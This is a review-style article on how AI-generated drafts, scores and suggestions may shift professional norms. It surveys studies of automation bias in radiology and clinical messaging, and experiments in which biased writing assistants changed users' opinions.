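# How AI-generated defaults may shift professional norms over time

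## What would it mean for AI defaults to change a profession's norms?

Professional norms are the shared habits and standards of an occupation, such as how a doctor words an uncertain diagnosis, what a lawyer checks before filing a brief, or how much evidence a scientist wants before calling a result a finding. Doctors, lawyers, judges and scientists now often start such work from something an AI system has produced, such as a draft, a risk score or a suggested answer. That starting point is a default, meaning that it stands unless the professional changes it. Psychologists have known for decades that automated suggestions sway the people who see them. It is much less clear whether long use of AI defaults also changes what a profession regards as normal or acceptable. A gradual, largely unnoticed change of that sort is called norm drift.

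In medicine, ambient documentation systems transcribe a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician then edits and signs. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with signed notes at University of California Health, which has piloted two commercial systems in its outpatient clinics since late 2023. The study focused on small edits to hedging language, such as when a clinician adds "likely" to the draft sentence "This patient has pneumonia".

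Clinicians who rewrote part of a draft added hedging where there had been none in 4,803 of 62,811 note sections and removed it altogether in 3,135. Some of that difference arose because the rewritten passages were longer than the originals. The rate of hedging rose only slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.0 hedges per hundred words. Still, the most common single word change was towards caution, with "likely" replaced by "possibly" 71 times.

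A doctor who makes such edits every day is applying a norm. *Cultural Compass* (2026), a framework for studying social norms in conversations with AI, distinguishes two senses of the word. A descriptive norm is what members of a profession commonly do, and an injunctive norm is what they think one should do or may acceptably do. Hedging seems to be both. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and described phrases such as "low suspicion" as a form of legal protection.

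Editing the draft at all is also a descriptive norm. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how heavily they edited: 175 edited moderately, 28 rewrote extensively, and only four signed their drafts almost unchanged.

A doctor reviewing the draft can make two well-known errors, automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion against other evidence, or missing something because the system did not flag it. For example, a doctor might sign "has pneumonia" although the X-ray is clear, or overlook a drug allergy because the draft left it out. Anchoring means keeping a judgement too close to a value or answer seen first. A doctor who would have written "possible pneumonia" on a blank page might read "has pneumonia", decide that this is too strong, and change it only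 to "probable pneumonia".

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Suppose that doctors in this clinic gradually stop adding "likely". Someone who blames the AI might mean any of four things:

- The AI changes the output while it is in use. Signed notes contain fewer hedges than the same doctors would have typed from scratch.
- The AI changes a person's later unaided judgement. On a day when the system is down, a doctor writes "has pneumonia" where she would once have written "likely has".
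- The AI changes what colleagues commonly do. Across the department, the bare diagnosis becomes the usual form.
- The AI changes what colleagues hold to be acceptable. A senior doctor checking a trainee's note no longer objects to the bare diagnosis, or strikes out "likely" as clutter.

People often run these together, and the slide usually goes down the list, from a change in assisted output to a change in standards.

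Assisted output is a poor guide to a person's later judgement because the person and the AI system both shape it. A busy doctor may keep a draft's wording because correcting it takes time, then return to her own wording when she writes without a draft. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, formalise this by treating the output of one episode of work as a function of the person's state, the AI system, the way the system delivers its help, and the task. A separate function describes how the episode changes the person's state for the next one, and knowing the output does not determine that function. Likewise, if the doctor's notes get worse when the system is down, she may have changed, or she may just be missing a useful tool.

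A change in some individuals also does not amount to a change in common practice. Colleagues may correct the doctor whose wording has slipped, and if ten doctors' habits moved in ten directions, the department's average would stay roughly the same. *Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026), a theoretical article on how AI-generated phrasing enters social practice, gives a reason to expect less cancelling out than usual. People who use the same few models choose among the same candidate phrasings, so their habits tend to shift in the same direction. The argument is plausible, but how much it matters depends on how heavily people edit.

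Common practice can also change without any change in people's unaided judgement. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, imagine an AI that recommends how to divide up work. In one office, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the same recommendations become default assignments, and employees must justify overriding them. The second office would probably follow the AI far more closely. A researcher who saw only the assignments might conclude that the staff had come to agree with the AI, when the only change was in who had to justify a decision.

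People can commonly do something without thinking it is right, a distinction long discussed in philosophy and social theory. Liapis and Panagopoulos start from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of social norms. In her account, a norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule provided that they expect others to follow it (empirical expectations) and believe that others expect them to follow it and may penalise them if they do not (normative expectations). From this and related accounts, the two authors derive three signs that an AI-derived form of words has become a norm, none of which can be found by counting unhedged notes: people correct departures from it, they notice its absence and want a reason, and it appears in templates, style guides or training materials.

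A group can even turn against a practice because it has become common. "Delve" became known as a mark of ChatGPT's prose, and its use in the abstracts of scientific preprints then fell markedly. Liapis and Panagopoulos read the fall as consistent with authors avoiding a word that had come to look machine-made. Yasseri and colleagues argue that an effect lasting beyond an encounter with an AI is not enough to establish a stable social norm, which also requires shared expectations and reinforcement from one encounter to the next. The earlier history of defaults and scores bears on how professions have made that step in the past.

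### Carry-over as a comparison between two histories

Of the four claims, the one about later unaided judgement is best suited to experiment. It concerns carry-over, a difference in unaided judgement caused by earlier work with an AI. Researchers usually look for carry-over with an unaided test, a task done without the AI. Interpreting the result requires knowing what to compare it with.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues answer that the comparison should be with another history of work. Take one person, and imagine two versions of the past six months, one with the AI and one without. Then stop the AI, wait a stated time, and test both versions unaided. The difference is what they call the residual contrast. Simplified, it reads

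Δ(τ) = X_AI(τ) − X_no AI(τ)

where X is whatever the test measures and τ is the time since the AI work ended. Nobody lives both histories, so in practice researchers assign people to one or the other at random and compare the group averages. The comparison history may also contain AI of a different kind, for instance a system that shows its suggestion only after the doctor has committed to an answer. The contrast then shows what one way of delivering help leaves behind relative to another.

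A hypothetical example shows why the definition needs both the second history and the waiting time. Two groups of trainee doctors initially average 8 hedges per note. For six months, one group works from AI drafts and the other types its own notes. A week after the drafts stop, both groups write notes unaided from the same recorded consultations, and the AI group averages 6 hedges. How much of that fall of 2 is due to the drafts depends on the other group. If the other group has also fallen to 6, perhaps because trainees grow more confident with experience, the residual contrast is zero. If it has risen to 10 because a new supervisor insists on caution, the contrast is −4, and a before-and-after comparison of the AI group alone would miss half of the effect.

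Before-and-after comparisons fail mainly because people change even without AI. They practise, tire, forget, get feedback and read new guidelines, so the difference from their starting point doesn't measure the AI's effect.

The contrast can also change after the AI drafts stop, for two different reasons. Suppose the AI group then averages 6 a week and the comparison group 8, a contrast of −2, and three months later the contrast has shrunk to −1. The AI group may have recovered to 7 while the comparison group stayed at 8. Or the AI group may have stayed at 6, with no recovery, while the comparison group drifted down to 7. Each group has to be examined separately to tell which happened. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on false beliefs about psychology, where much of the apparent fading came from the comparison group.

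A large recent study shows how easily the problem arises with norms. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 members of the public talked to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Before and after, they rated how acceptable it is for people to turn to chatbots for various things, which is a measure of injunctive norms. The ratings rose by an average of 0.17 points for seeking advice, 0.45 for seeking care, 0.47 for seeking friendship and 0.74 for sharing intimate information.

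Five days with a chatbot may have loosened people's standards, but the study cannot establish this because all three groups used one. Participants' ratings may also have changed because they were answering the same questions a second time or had guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The random assignment does support a narrower comparison between two kinds of chatbot use. Immediately after the last session, participants whose chatbot remembered their earlier conversations were less willing to call advice-seeking acceptable than those whose chatbot remembered nothing, by 0.22 points after adjustment for their starting views.

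The same logic applies to a whole profession, although researchers cannot randomly assign professions to use AI. Liapis and Panagopoulos define the change attributable to AI as the gap between the language actually in circulation and the language that would have circulated had nobody taken up AI-generated material. Researchers have to estimate the latter, for example by extending the trend from the years before the technology arrived. One such analysis, which Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, compared word frequencies with earlier trends and estimated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024. The estimate covers only what scientists do, and finding out whether they approve of it requires other methods.

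### A shifted standard or a lost skill

Even a clean residual contrast is ambiguous. If radiologists judge scans differently after a year with an AI, they may have changed how much evidence they want before calling a scan abnormal, or they may have become worse at telling abnormal scans from normal ones. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates a person's decision threshold, which is how much evidence they require before giving a particular answer, from their discrimination, which is how well they tell the cases apart wherever the threshold lies.

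In the theory, each scan gives the reader an impression of a certain strength. The strengths follow a bell curve for normal scans and an equally wide bell curve with a higher average for abnormal ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the discrimination score, written d′ ("d-prime"). The reader calls a scan abnormal when the strength of the impression exceeds the threshold. A neutral threshold lies halfway between the two averages.

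A reader might catch 80% of abnormal scans and wrongly flag 20% of normal ones. On a standard bell curve, 80% of cases lie below a point 0.84 standard deviations above the average, and 20% lie below a point 0.84 standard deviations below it. Subtracting the second value from the first gives d′ = 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68. The reader's threshold is neutral because both error rates are 20%.

If the threshold becomes laxer by 0.4 standard deviations while d′ stays at 1.68, the reader accepts weaker evidence of abnormality, and so catches more disease but raises more false alarms. If the threshold instead stays neutral and d′ falls to 1.0, the reader misses more disease and also raises more false alarms.

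| Reader | Abnormal scans caught | Normal scans wrongly flagged | Accuracy if 1 scan in 10 is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Laxer threshold, same d′ | 89% | 33% | 69% |
| Neutral threshold, d′ = 1.0 | 69% | 31% | 69% |

The first change is a shifted standard and the second is a lost skill. A hospital that recorded only false alarms could hardly tell them apart, because it would find 33% in one case and 31% in the other. Overall accuracy wouldn't separate them on this caseload either, since it drops from 80% to 69% in both. The share of abnormal scans caught is the only one of these measures that distinguishes them, rising in one case and falling in the other. A test therefore has to include both normal and abnormal cases with known answers, and score them separately. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues raise this difficulty about an experiment with medical students.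 In that experiment, the correct answer to every case of one crucial type was "positive", so a higher score could reflect either greater skill or a greater readiness to answer "positive".

Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, would appear as a fall in d′. A changed view of how the task should be done would more likely appear in the threshold, so thresholds are especially important for studying norms. The threshold measures how sure a reader must be before recording a finding as pneumonia, which is a matter of professional standards. One reader's threshold becomes part of a descriptive norm only when colleagues commonly share it, and part of an injunctive norm only when they would defend it. A laxer threshold may also be an improvement. Where a missed tumour does far more harm than a needless second scan, the reader who catches 89% may serve patients better than the one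 who catches 80%.

### The 2026 arguments about drift

Several authors argued during 2026 that something like norm drift is happening or is likely to happen. *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles* (Bate and Lloyd, 2026) makes the most direct argument, which concerns offices. It uses "value drift" to mean a slow change in what people at work regard as normal or acceptable as they adapt their habits to what the AI does easily and persuasively. In one example, a manager has an AI draft performance feedback to avoid a hard conversation. The tone gets smoother, but it becomes harder to find out who made which judgments. In another, a sole trader answers customers with instant AI-written replies until good service comes to mean speed. Bate and Lloyd think these changes go unnoticed because nobody breaks a rule.

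This is a claim about injunctive norms, the hardest of the four to establish, and the article is an opinion piece without data. Its main precedent is that social media changed people's sense of what is private, which it asserts but does not measure.

Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, offer a more developed mechanism. They define drift as a gradual, often unnoticed shift from a baseline towards a state that a person would not typically reach alone. Cognitive drift affects people's beliefs, their interpretations and how confident they need to be before accepting something. Behavioral drift affects what they delegate, what they verify and when they act. On their account, chatbots are fluent, responsive and inclined to agree, which people usually take as signs of competence or truth.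 People then become more confident without new information, ask narrower questions and see less need to check. These changes could spread from one user to family and colleagues, including people who never use the AI, and eventually lower the standard of evidence that a whole population accepts.

They present this as a framework with conjectures, and propose that future research measure drift through repeated sampling and logs of how people search and verify. They also note that drift need not be harmful, since learning is also a gradual change. One of their professional examples is a lawyer who cited non-existent cases in court after relying on ChatGPT. This single failure to check an AI's output is good evidence of automation bias but almost no evidence of drift, because it doesn't show that the lawyer, or the bar, had come to check less than before.

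A related idea has more experimental support. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes "norm leakage", in which the curt, commanding habits that people practise on chatbots carry over into how they treat one another. It relies on a set of experiments in which 1,261 participants all worked with the same GPT-4 model. Some believed it was an AI, and others believed it was a person called Alex. Those who believed it was an AI then judged an unrelated person's work more harshly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The experiments had a proper comparison group and found a real carry-over effect, but the effect was short-term and concerned manners and harshness more than professional standards. Gu and colleagues say it is unclear how long the effect lasts or how large it is in the real world.

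Liapis and Panagopoulos argue that if a modest share of what circulates in a field comes from a stable stock of AI phrasings, and people keep reusing them, the field moves towards that stock even though no single year's change is noticeable. For example, if new wording replaces 5% of a field's remaining older wording each year and stays in use, about 40% of the field's wording is new after ten years. This result depends entirely on the new wording staying. They describe their paper as conceptual and present their example of AI phrasing hardening into school marking criteria as a possibility, without claiming that it has happened anywhere.

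These are all arguments that drift could occur, supported at most by short experiments. None of them measures a change in a profession's norms over time. The direction of any drift is also uncertain. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026), which studies PhD researchers, allows that uses of AI they first consider inappropriate may become normal as colleagues adopt them, but also that new knowledge about AI's effects may strengthen boundaries that used to be weak.

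## How far do AI suggestions move professional decisions while they are in view?

The evidence that AI suggestions change professional work while they are on the screen is much stronger than the evidence that they cause professional norms to drift. In experiments, doctors who see a wrong suggestion often adopt it, including experienced ones. But the most striking figures make the harm look greater than it is, and doctors also ignore much correct advice.

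### Why a default pulls

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages by editing AI drafts. One message concerned a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The AI draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five doctors noticed that it had left out the ketoacidosis.

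Effort may be part of the explanation. A doctor who accepts the draft only has to press send, but one who rejects it has to write a new reply and perhaps go through the child's records first. Rejecting a suggestion takes more effort when it is hard to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to an AI as checking gets harder.

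A draft also reads as a recommendation. The doctor may assume her employer would not supply a system that was usually wrong, and her experience will tend to confirm this, since 14 of the 18 drafts in the simulation contained no significant error. Deferring to an adviser with a good record is often sensible, and doctors do it with people too. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

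Once the doctor has read the draft, it becomes her reference point. She looks for problems with the reply instead of working out what is wrong with the child, as she would have done without a draft. She might add a line about fluids and rightly feel that she has improved the reply, but the advice still assumes that the child has a stomach virus.

The AI's draft may also narrow which alternatives come to mind, so that a doctor weighs one stomach bug against another and never thinks of diabetes. *Four fields, one week* (Bihorac, 2026) summarises the physician Yair Edden's argument that doctors rarely reach a diagnosis they have not first imagined. An AI that drafts and orders the possibilities therefore influences which ones they imagine. Martin's *The AI Law Professor* makes a similar case about lawyers, arguing that when they accept the AI's first draft, they also accept a direction, a framing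 and a theory of the case. Neither source tested the idea.

These mechanisms call for different remedies. A one-click way to discard the draft would reduce the effort, but it wouldn't help a doctor who had never thought of diabetes. Most experiments record only the final answer, so they show how much a suggestion changes that answer but not why.

### Weight of advice

Psychologists often measure the pull of a suggestion by asking how far a person moves towards it:

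weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a doctor puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60%, and settles on 30%. The weight she gives the AI's estimate is (30 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way toward it. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the estimate and 1 if she adopted it.

A doctor can be right to give an AI's suggestion a lot of weight. If she and the AI were equally accurate and made unrelated errors, her best policy would be to move halfway toward its suggestion, and if the AI were much more accurate, she should move further. How well she uses the AI depends on whether she gives more weight to its good advice than to its bad advice.

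The formula requires an initial estimate, so it can't be used when a doctor sees the AI's figure before making one. It also requires answers that fall on a scale, which rules out diagnoses such as a virus or diabetes. For these, the nearest equivalent is how often people who initially disagree with the AI switch to its answer.

### The mammography experiment

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each mammogram the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system, which the researchers had in fact simulated. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

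| Readers | Number | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists most when the AI's false suggestion made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). On a score of how far such suggestions biased their ratings, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0, moderately experienced ones 2.4 and very experienced ones 1.2. The very experienced group had over 15 years of practice on average.

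The inexperienced radiologists were 60 percentage points less accurate with wrong advice than with correct advice, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that gap wrong advice caused, because nobody read the mammograms without advice. If these readers would have got 50% right unaided, correct advice added about 30 points and wrong advice took away about 30. The mammograms with wrong advice may also have been harder to read.

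Sánchez adds that the error rate, 30% of the main set, was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. Low stakes probably make people less careful. The high error rate could make them more or less careful. Readers who notice many errors should trust the system less, and Biro and colleagues point out that complacency tends to grow as automation becomes more reliable. With a better system, doctors might therefore follow a larger share of the errors and still do much less harm. If an AI is wrong in 30% of cases and doctors follow half of its errors, they make 150 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If it is wrong in 2% and they follow 80% of its errors, they make 16.

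### Wrong advice against an unaided reading

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) make the missing comparison for a different task in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. They showed 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, each of which was normal, had fluid behind it or was acutely infected. Participants first diagnosed all 21 unaided, then saw them again in a new order with diagnostic probabilities from a fictitious AI. The probabilities favoured the wrong diagnosis for three images, an error rate of 14%.

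Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% when participants saw the advice. It fell from 41% to 25% on the three images with wrong advice and rose from 67% to 83% on the other 18. With the advice in view, participants did 58 points worse on the images with wrong advice than on the rest, but nearly half of that gap was already there. They had done 26 points worse on the same images before seeing any advice. Part of the 60-point gap for the mammograms may also have been there without the advice, so that gap may overstate the advice's effect.

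Hedman and colleagues also cast some doubt on how experience protects people. The table shows accuracy on the three images with wrong advice:

| Clinical experience | Unaided | With the wrong advice in view |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 35% | 17% |
| Up to 5 years | 40% | 24% |
| 6–10 years | 42% | 27% |
| 11 years or more | 56% | 36% |

The most experienced doctors did best when shown wrong advice because they had started higher. They lost 20 points, slightly more than the students. As a share of their correct answers, though, they lost less, a little over a third compared with about half for the students.

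Experience made a clearer difference in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers stayed at 19. With only nine readers, though, one or two who were unusually independent could have produced the difference.

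Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, report a sharper contrast between trainees and fully trained clinicians, but from even less data. They asked 21 clinicians and trainees to judge four real case files each, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours and suggested a decision. The suggestion was wrong in 10 of the 42 assisted decisions. Trainees made four of those 10 decisions and got none right, while fully trained clinicians made six and got four right. Overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

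In one of those cases, the researchers had accidentally left in the file a sentence stating that the child had autism, while the software suggested the opposite. Two of the six clinicians who saw the suggestion got the case right. So did three of the six who didn't see it, so clinicians can evidently miss an explicit statement in the file even without an AI suggestion.

These studies all concern bad suggestions that people followed. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study, with ten British breast-screening readers and 60 examinations, that included findings the AI failed to flag. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study deliberately included many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without the AI.

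### Language models, and good advice that doctors ignore

Language models give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested what happens when that advice is wrong. Its 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

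Physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given sound ones scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 20. This difference is averaged over all six cases, but only three had flawed recommendations. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. As with the mammograms, no group worked unaided, so the comparison is only between bad advice and good advice.

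All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Dratsch has suggested that teaching users how a system reasons might protect them. This result counts against that idea but doesn't refute it because, as Sánchez notes, the study had no untrained group, which might have done even worse.

Doctors can also give AI suggestions too little weight. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to use conventional reference sources alone or with GPT-4. The median reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly, stuck to their own first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations.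 *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance. GPT-4 is old by the standards of late 2026, and doctors lose more by ignoring a better model.

When participants in the eardrum study had been wrong and the AI was right, they corrected their answer in 784 of 1,530 cases (51%). When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave up the right answer in 174 of 322 cases (54%). On these counts, they could hardly tell good advice from bad, and their accuracy improved overall only because most of the advice was good. The counts should be treated with some caution because they imply 70% accuracy with the AI, while Hedman and colleagues report 75%. If 75% is correct, participants may have accepted up to about two thirds of the AI's corrections, which would make them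 somewhat more discerning.

In practice, the benefits of good AI advice can easily outweigh the harm from bad advice. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial, MASAI, that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported programme found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, even though automation bias may well have caused some misses. It also reduced staff's screen-reading workload by 44%.

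### How much of a draft survives

A draft gives clinicians much more to accept or reject than a score does, and hospital records show how much of a draft they keep. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) covers 919 replies that 100 physicians at a Dutch hospital sent to patients over 16 weeks. For each message, the physician chose whether to start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page.

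Writers started from the AI draft in 58% of cases but often deleted nearly all of it. Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, kept a substantial part of the draft. In those replies, a median of 86% of the draft's words remained. Replies written from scratch contained 16% of the words in the unused draft, which suggests roughly how much overlap occurs by chance.

The drafts seem to have affected length too. Replies that kept a substantial part of the draft had a median of 54 words, compared with 34 for replies written from scratch, although the AI's drafts were similar in length for both groups. Physicians may have chosen the draft when they wanted to write more. But if the drafts made replies longer, widespread use would lengthen a hospital's usual reply without changing any physician's view of how long a reply should be.

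In New York, 75 health professionals used an even smaller share of the AI drafts, 19.4% over about ten months, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Refining the system's prompts raised use from 12% to 20%. NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* explains that they too could start with the draft or write from scratch. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also finds low use across hospital pilots, along with near-universal editing.

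In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words across 960 consultation notes drafted by ambient AI systems, and left 143 unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another.

One explanation for the contrast is that someone has to choose to use an inbox draft, whereas the ambient note is the default. But the ambient system also has an easier task, since it writes up a conversation that has just taken place, while an inbox system has to predict what the doctor would want to tell the patient. Clinicians may therefore keep more of the ambient notes simply because more of them are right.

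The amount of AI-drafted text that clinicians keep is also an imperfect measure of how much the draft influenced their judgement. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes physicians who kept a draft's pleasantries but changed its substance. In one example from *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, the physician kept the opening paragraph and added details about the patient to the next one. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians also often correct names, doses and test details in notes.

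Conversely, a doctor can rewrite nearly every sentence of an AI draft and keep its central idea. In an example from the Dutch hospital, the AI's draft advised a patient recovering from norovirus to wait three weeks before sending a stool sample. The doctor rewrote the reply in a warmer tone, discussed further tests and advised waiting four weeks. We can't tell from the edit alone whether four weeks was simply her clinical opinion or whether she would have given quite different advice without the draft.

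The simulation by Biro and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers knew which drafts were wrong. Besides the missed ketoacidosis, the four faulty drafts contained a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination and a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. On average they missed two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor addressed all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Even so, 90% said they trusted the drafts. The simulation had no group writing from scratch, so some of these doctors might have missed the signs of a clot anyway, although they would have been very unlikely to misspell the drug name in the same way.

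Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of how much of an AI draft survives in a lawyer's filed brief or a judge's signed judgment. Martin's warning about first drafts is the opinion of a legal AI company's founder. It relies on a 1974 paper by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a random number from a wheel influenced people's estimates of unrelated quantities. The medical figures may not apply to law, because a doctor can check a note against the consultation she remembers, while a lawyer has no such record of the arguments a draft leaves out. This could make legal drafts more influential than clinical notes, though nobody appears to have measured it.

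### Seeing the AI before or after one's own judgement

A professional who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion has her own reference point and has already thought of some alternatives. Changing her answer then takes effort, so she is more likely to keep it. This should protect her from bad advice, but it may also make her resist good advice, as the physicians with GPT-4 perhaps did.

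*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of ten radiology residents in Romania. The residents first rated 223 breasts unaided. Four weeks later they saw the images again, along with their own earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI system with no planted errors. Because the residents could see their earlier ratings, those ratings were in effect the default.

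The residents changed only 216 of 2,230 ratings (9.7%) after seeing the AI's suggestions. Of those changes, 60.6% moved closer to the ratings of two expert radiologists and 37.0% moved further away. The share of breasts in the experts' top two categories of suspicion that the residents recognised rose from 72.0% to 82.3%. The share of other breasts that they rated correctly stayed at about 94%, so they seem to have become better at identifying suspicious breasts without becoming more likely to flag the others. However, nobody re-read the images without the AI, so part of the gain may come from a second look.

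The residents mostly changed their ratings in the direction the AI indicated. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 ratings and lowered 3, and when it found nothing, they lowered 67 and raised 12. They changed about a quarter of their ratings at the two lowest levels of initial confidence, compared with 3.6% at the highest.

AI suggestions can still influence people who make their own judgment first. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 radiographers and students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand before showing them an AI's output. The AI was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved participants' accuracy when it was right but not when it was wrong, and their trust in it fell as the study went on.

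The Romanian residents changed 9.7% of their ratings, while the German radiologists' accuracy collapsed, but this difference can't be credited to whether they saw the AI's advice before or after judging. The residents used a real AI with no planted errors, and it presumably agreed with them in many cases. Testing the effect of order would require randomly assigning professionals to see the same advice either before or after committing to an answer, which none of these studies did. Martin suggests that lawyers ask the AI for three different framings of a case, each with its best argument and main weakness, before asking for any draft. This keeps more possibilities open, but it is a weaker safeguard than judging first because the possibilities still come from the AI.

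Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also protect the answer better than it protects confidence. The Romanian residents became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57. In 325 readings they changed their confidence but not their rating, so an audit of the ratings alone would have missed the change. In 83% of these readings, they explained the change by saying they trusted the AI over their initial judgement.

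## Does writing with an AI change what the writer thinks?

A radiologist who accepts an AI's rating only has to agree with it, but someone who writes with an AI builds on its suggestions in sentences that express her own view, and doing so may change that view. Short experiments have found such changes in surveys that people answered after writing. But the participants were members of the public who wrote once, about public issues, with assistants that researchers had deliberately biased.

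### Biased suggestions and later opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote unaided. The others had an assistant, powered by the language model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation when they paused, which they could accept word by word. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good for society for one group of these participants and bad for the other.

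Participants were about twice as likely as the control group to argue the assistant's side. Convenience may explain some of this shift, since paid participants have reason to finish quickly, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. The shift was largest among people who spent less than 160 seconds writing, at 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, but those who took four to six minutes still shifted by 0.20. Participants also wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

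In the survey afterwards, 35% of those who wrote unaided said social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. The difference is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the assistant that was critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. The opinions in the posts shifted by about half a standard deviation, so anyone judging by the posts alone would have overestimated how far people had changed their minds.

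The experiment covered one topic, and the researchers asked about participants' earlier opinions only at the end, when the assistant could already have influenced their answers. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that the team saw the effect again on a second topic.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two further experiments with a total of 2,582 participants, published in Science Advances in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. They preregistered both experiments, committing to their plans in advance. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

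In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some used GPT-3.5 autocomplete that favoured testing and suggested about 24 words at a time, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide its purpose.

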